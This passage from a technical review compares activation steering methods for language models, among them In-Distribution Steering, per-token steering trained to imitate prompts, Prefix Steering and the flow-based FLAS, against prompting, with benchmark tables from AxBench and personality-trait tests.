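Both theories describe what happens when the user increases a single steering strength. But one strength may be too weak for some tokens and too strong for others, as Gu and colleagues found with PPLM. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) sets the strength at each token to the largest value that keeps the activation within the normal range for texts with the target behavior. That range covers 95% of the activations from example prompts, using a distance measure that allows more variation in some directions than in others.

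In the two-dimensional example, suppose the normal range is a circle of radius 2 around the positive average, (5, 2). An activation at (2, 1) can move by up to 1.63 times v before it leaves the far side of the circle. One at (4, 2) is already inside and can move by only 0.92 times v. If the line of movement never enters the circle, the method stops at the point on the line closest to the circle.

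Vogels and colleagues compared their method with fixed-strength steering and another adaptive method on six models and seven datasets. Their method had the best average rank for control on multiple-choice and classification tasks. In open-ended generation, it offered the best compromise between control and perplexity. This supports the idea that keeping activations in their usual range protects fluency, but the comparison didn't include prompting.

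Heyman and Vandeputte doubt that steering should make an attribute equally present at every token. They measured a prompt's effect on a model's activations by recording the activations for the same reply with and without the prompt and taking the difference. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at all at others. Adding a constant vector can't reproduce this pattern, and neither can a method that makes the attribute equally present everywhere.

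Their own method imitates the prompt. It replaces h with

h + α · λ(h) · v, where λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

The trained parameters *w* and *b* determine the steering strength λ at each token, which is zero where no steering is needed. Training makes the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. For the personality traits, training uses only replies in which the prompt worked, so steering could outperform prompting.

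Activation steering outscored prompting on AxBench when applied at every layer. It scored 0.871 against 0.731 with Gemma 2 2B, and 1.120 against 1.075 with the 9B model. The improvement came from expressing the concepts more strongly, but the 2B model's replies became noticeably less relevant to the question, so part of the gain reflects a trade of relevance for stronger control.

The comparison at equal coherence is more convincing for the three personality traits. The table gives trait scores at the same coherence as the prompted replies. Every steering method in the table except difference of means was trained to imitate the activations that prompting produces.

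| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Strength set per token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant strength, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Strength set per token, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

Setting the steering strength separately for each token helped all three models when the method steered only one layer. When it steered every layer, a constant strength did about as well, so most of the improvement over difference of means came from better training and from steering more layers. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers can partly correct steering applied in the wrong place.

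Prompts remained better at some formatting instructions. With Gemma 2 9B, a prompt produced the right format 85.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for the best steering method. A single vector can't represent a request such as "use three sections", because the number changes between requests. Combining a prompt with steering raised Gemma's accuracy to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence. With Mistral 7B, the same combination raised accuracy from 61.8% to 85.5%, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5.

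### Steering only the first few tokens

A prompt affects a reply only through the context. *Prefix Steering*, the method in *One Token Can Be Enough*, is similar in that it adds a vector only at the last token of the prompt and sometimes at the next four positions. Later tokens can still attend to the changed activations, and the words the model has already written also influence what follows. In one example, steering a single token made the model begin its reply with "Sorry", and it then refused a harmful request without further steering.

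The paper proves that, under simplified conditions, changing one token's activation can have exactly the same effect on an attention head as adding a word to the prompt. It also shows that stronger steering can make up for steering fewer tokens. If four tokens receive equal attention, steering one of them at strength 0.4 has roughly the same effect as steering all four at 0.1. These results cover one attention head with the rest of the context held fixed, so they don't prove that a whole steered model behaves like a prompted one.

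In tests on four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, steering only one or five tokens often gave much of the control of continuous steering, with less loss of accuracy on knowledge or maths questions. This brief steering even affected the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting answers in a box, while steering gave more control over safety and writing answers in plain text. The models may already tend to box their answers, which would make an instruction to avoid boxes harder to follow.

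Continuous steering still gave more control in some cases. The study measured accuracy, not fluency, so it shows that brief steering harms a model's abilities less, but it doesn't show whether the text reads better.

### Flow-based steering

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, replace the fixed vector with a small network that moves each activation in several steps. At each step, the network reads the current activation and a written description of the concept, *c*, and computes a new direction:

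h_{k+1} = h_k + (T/N) · f(h_k, kT/N, c)

*N* is the number of steps, usually three, and *T* is the control strength. If *f* always returned the same vector, this would be ordinary activation steering. Jin and colleagues trained the network on replies for about 16,000 AxBench concepts, with the base model frozen. They also penalised the network for moving activations in similar directions for different concepts.

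The method, FLAS, then steered towards concepts left out of its training, with one strength for all of them:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, an earlier method that computes a vector from a description | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.015 | 1.113 |

FLAS has a large lead over prompting on the 2B model, but I'd treat the 9B result as a tie. The lead there is only 0.022, while the 95% confidence interval for FLAS on the 2B model extends about 0.046 on either side of its score. The prompting scores also come from an earlier paper with a different set of held-out concepts.

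Using one steering step instead of three lowered the score on the 2B model from 1.015 to 0.837, which was still above the score for prompting. Early steps pointed in quite different directions from later ones, so the activations followed a curved path. The total movement also varied greatly from token to token. Both findings are evidence against the assumption that activations throughout a text should be moved by the same amount in a straight line.

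FLAS also tolerated high strengths better than ordinary steering vectors, which collapsed, but it still had a trade-off between control and fluency. At twice the usual strength on the 2B model, the concept score reached 1.33 out of 2, but fluency was only about 0.85. Without the penalty for similar directions, fluency at that strength fell to about 0.2.

Prompting needed no training, while FLAS learned from thousands of examples of the kind of reply that scores well on AxBench. FLAS overtook the prompting baseline only after training on somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts. A fairer comparison would fine-tune a model on the same replies, with the concept written in the prompt. In Castillo and colleagues' tests of Mancelle-3B, described earlier, this kind of fine-tuning made a prompted Pythia model express concepts much more strongly.
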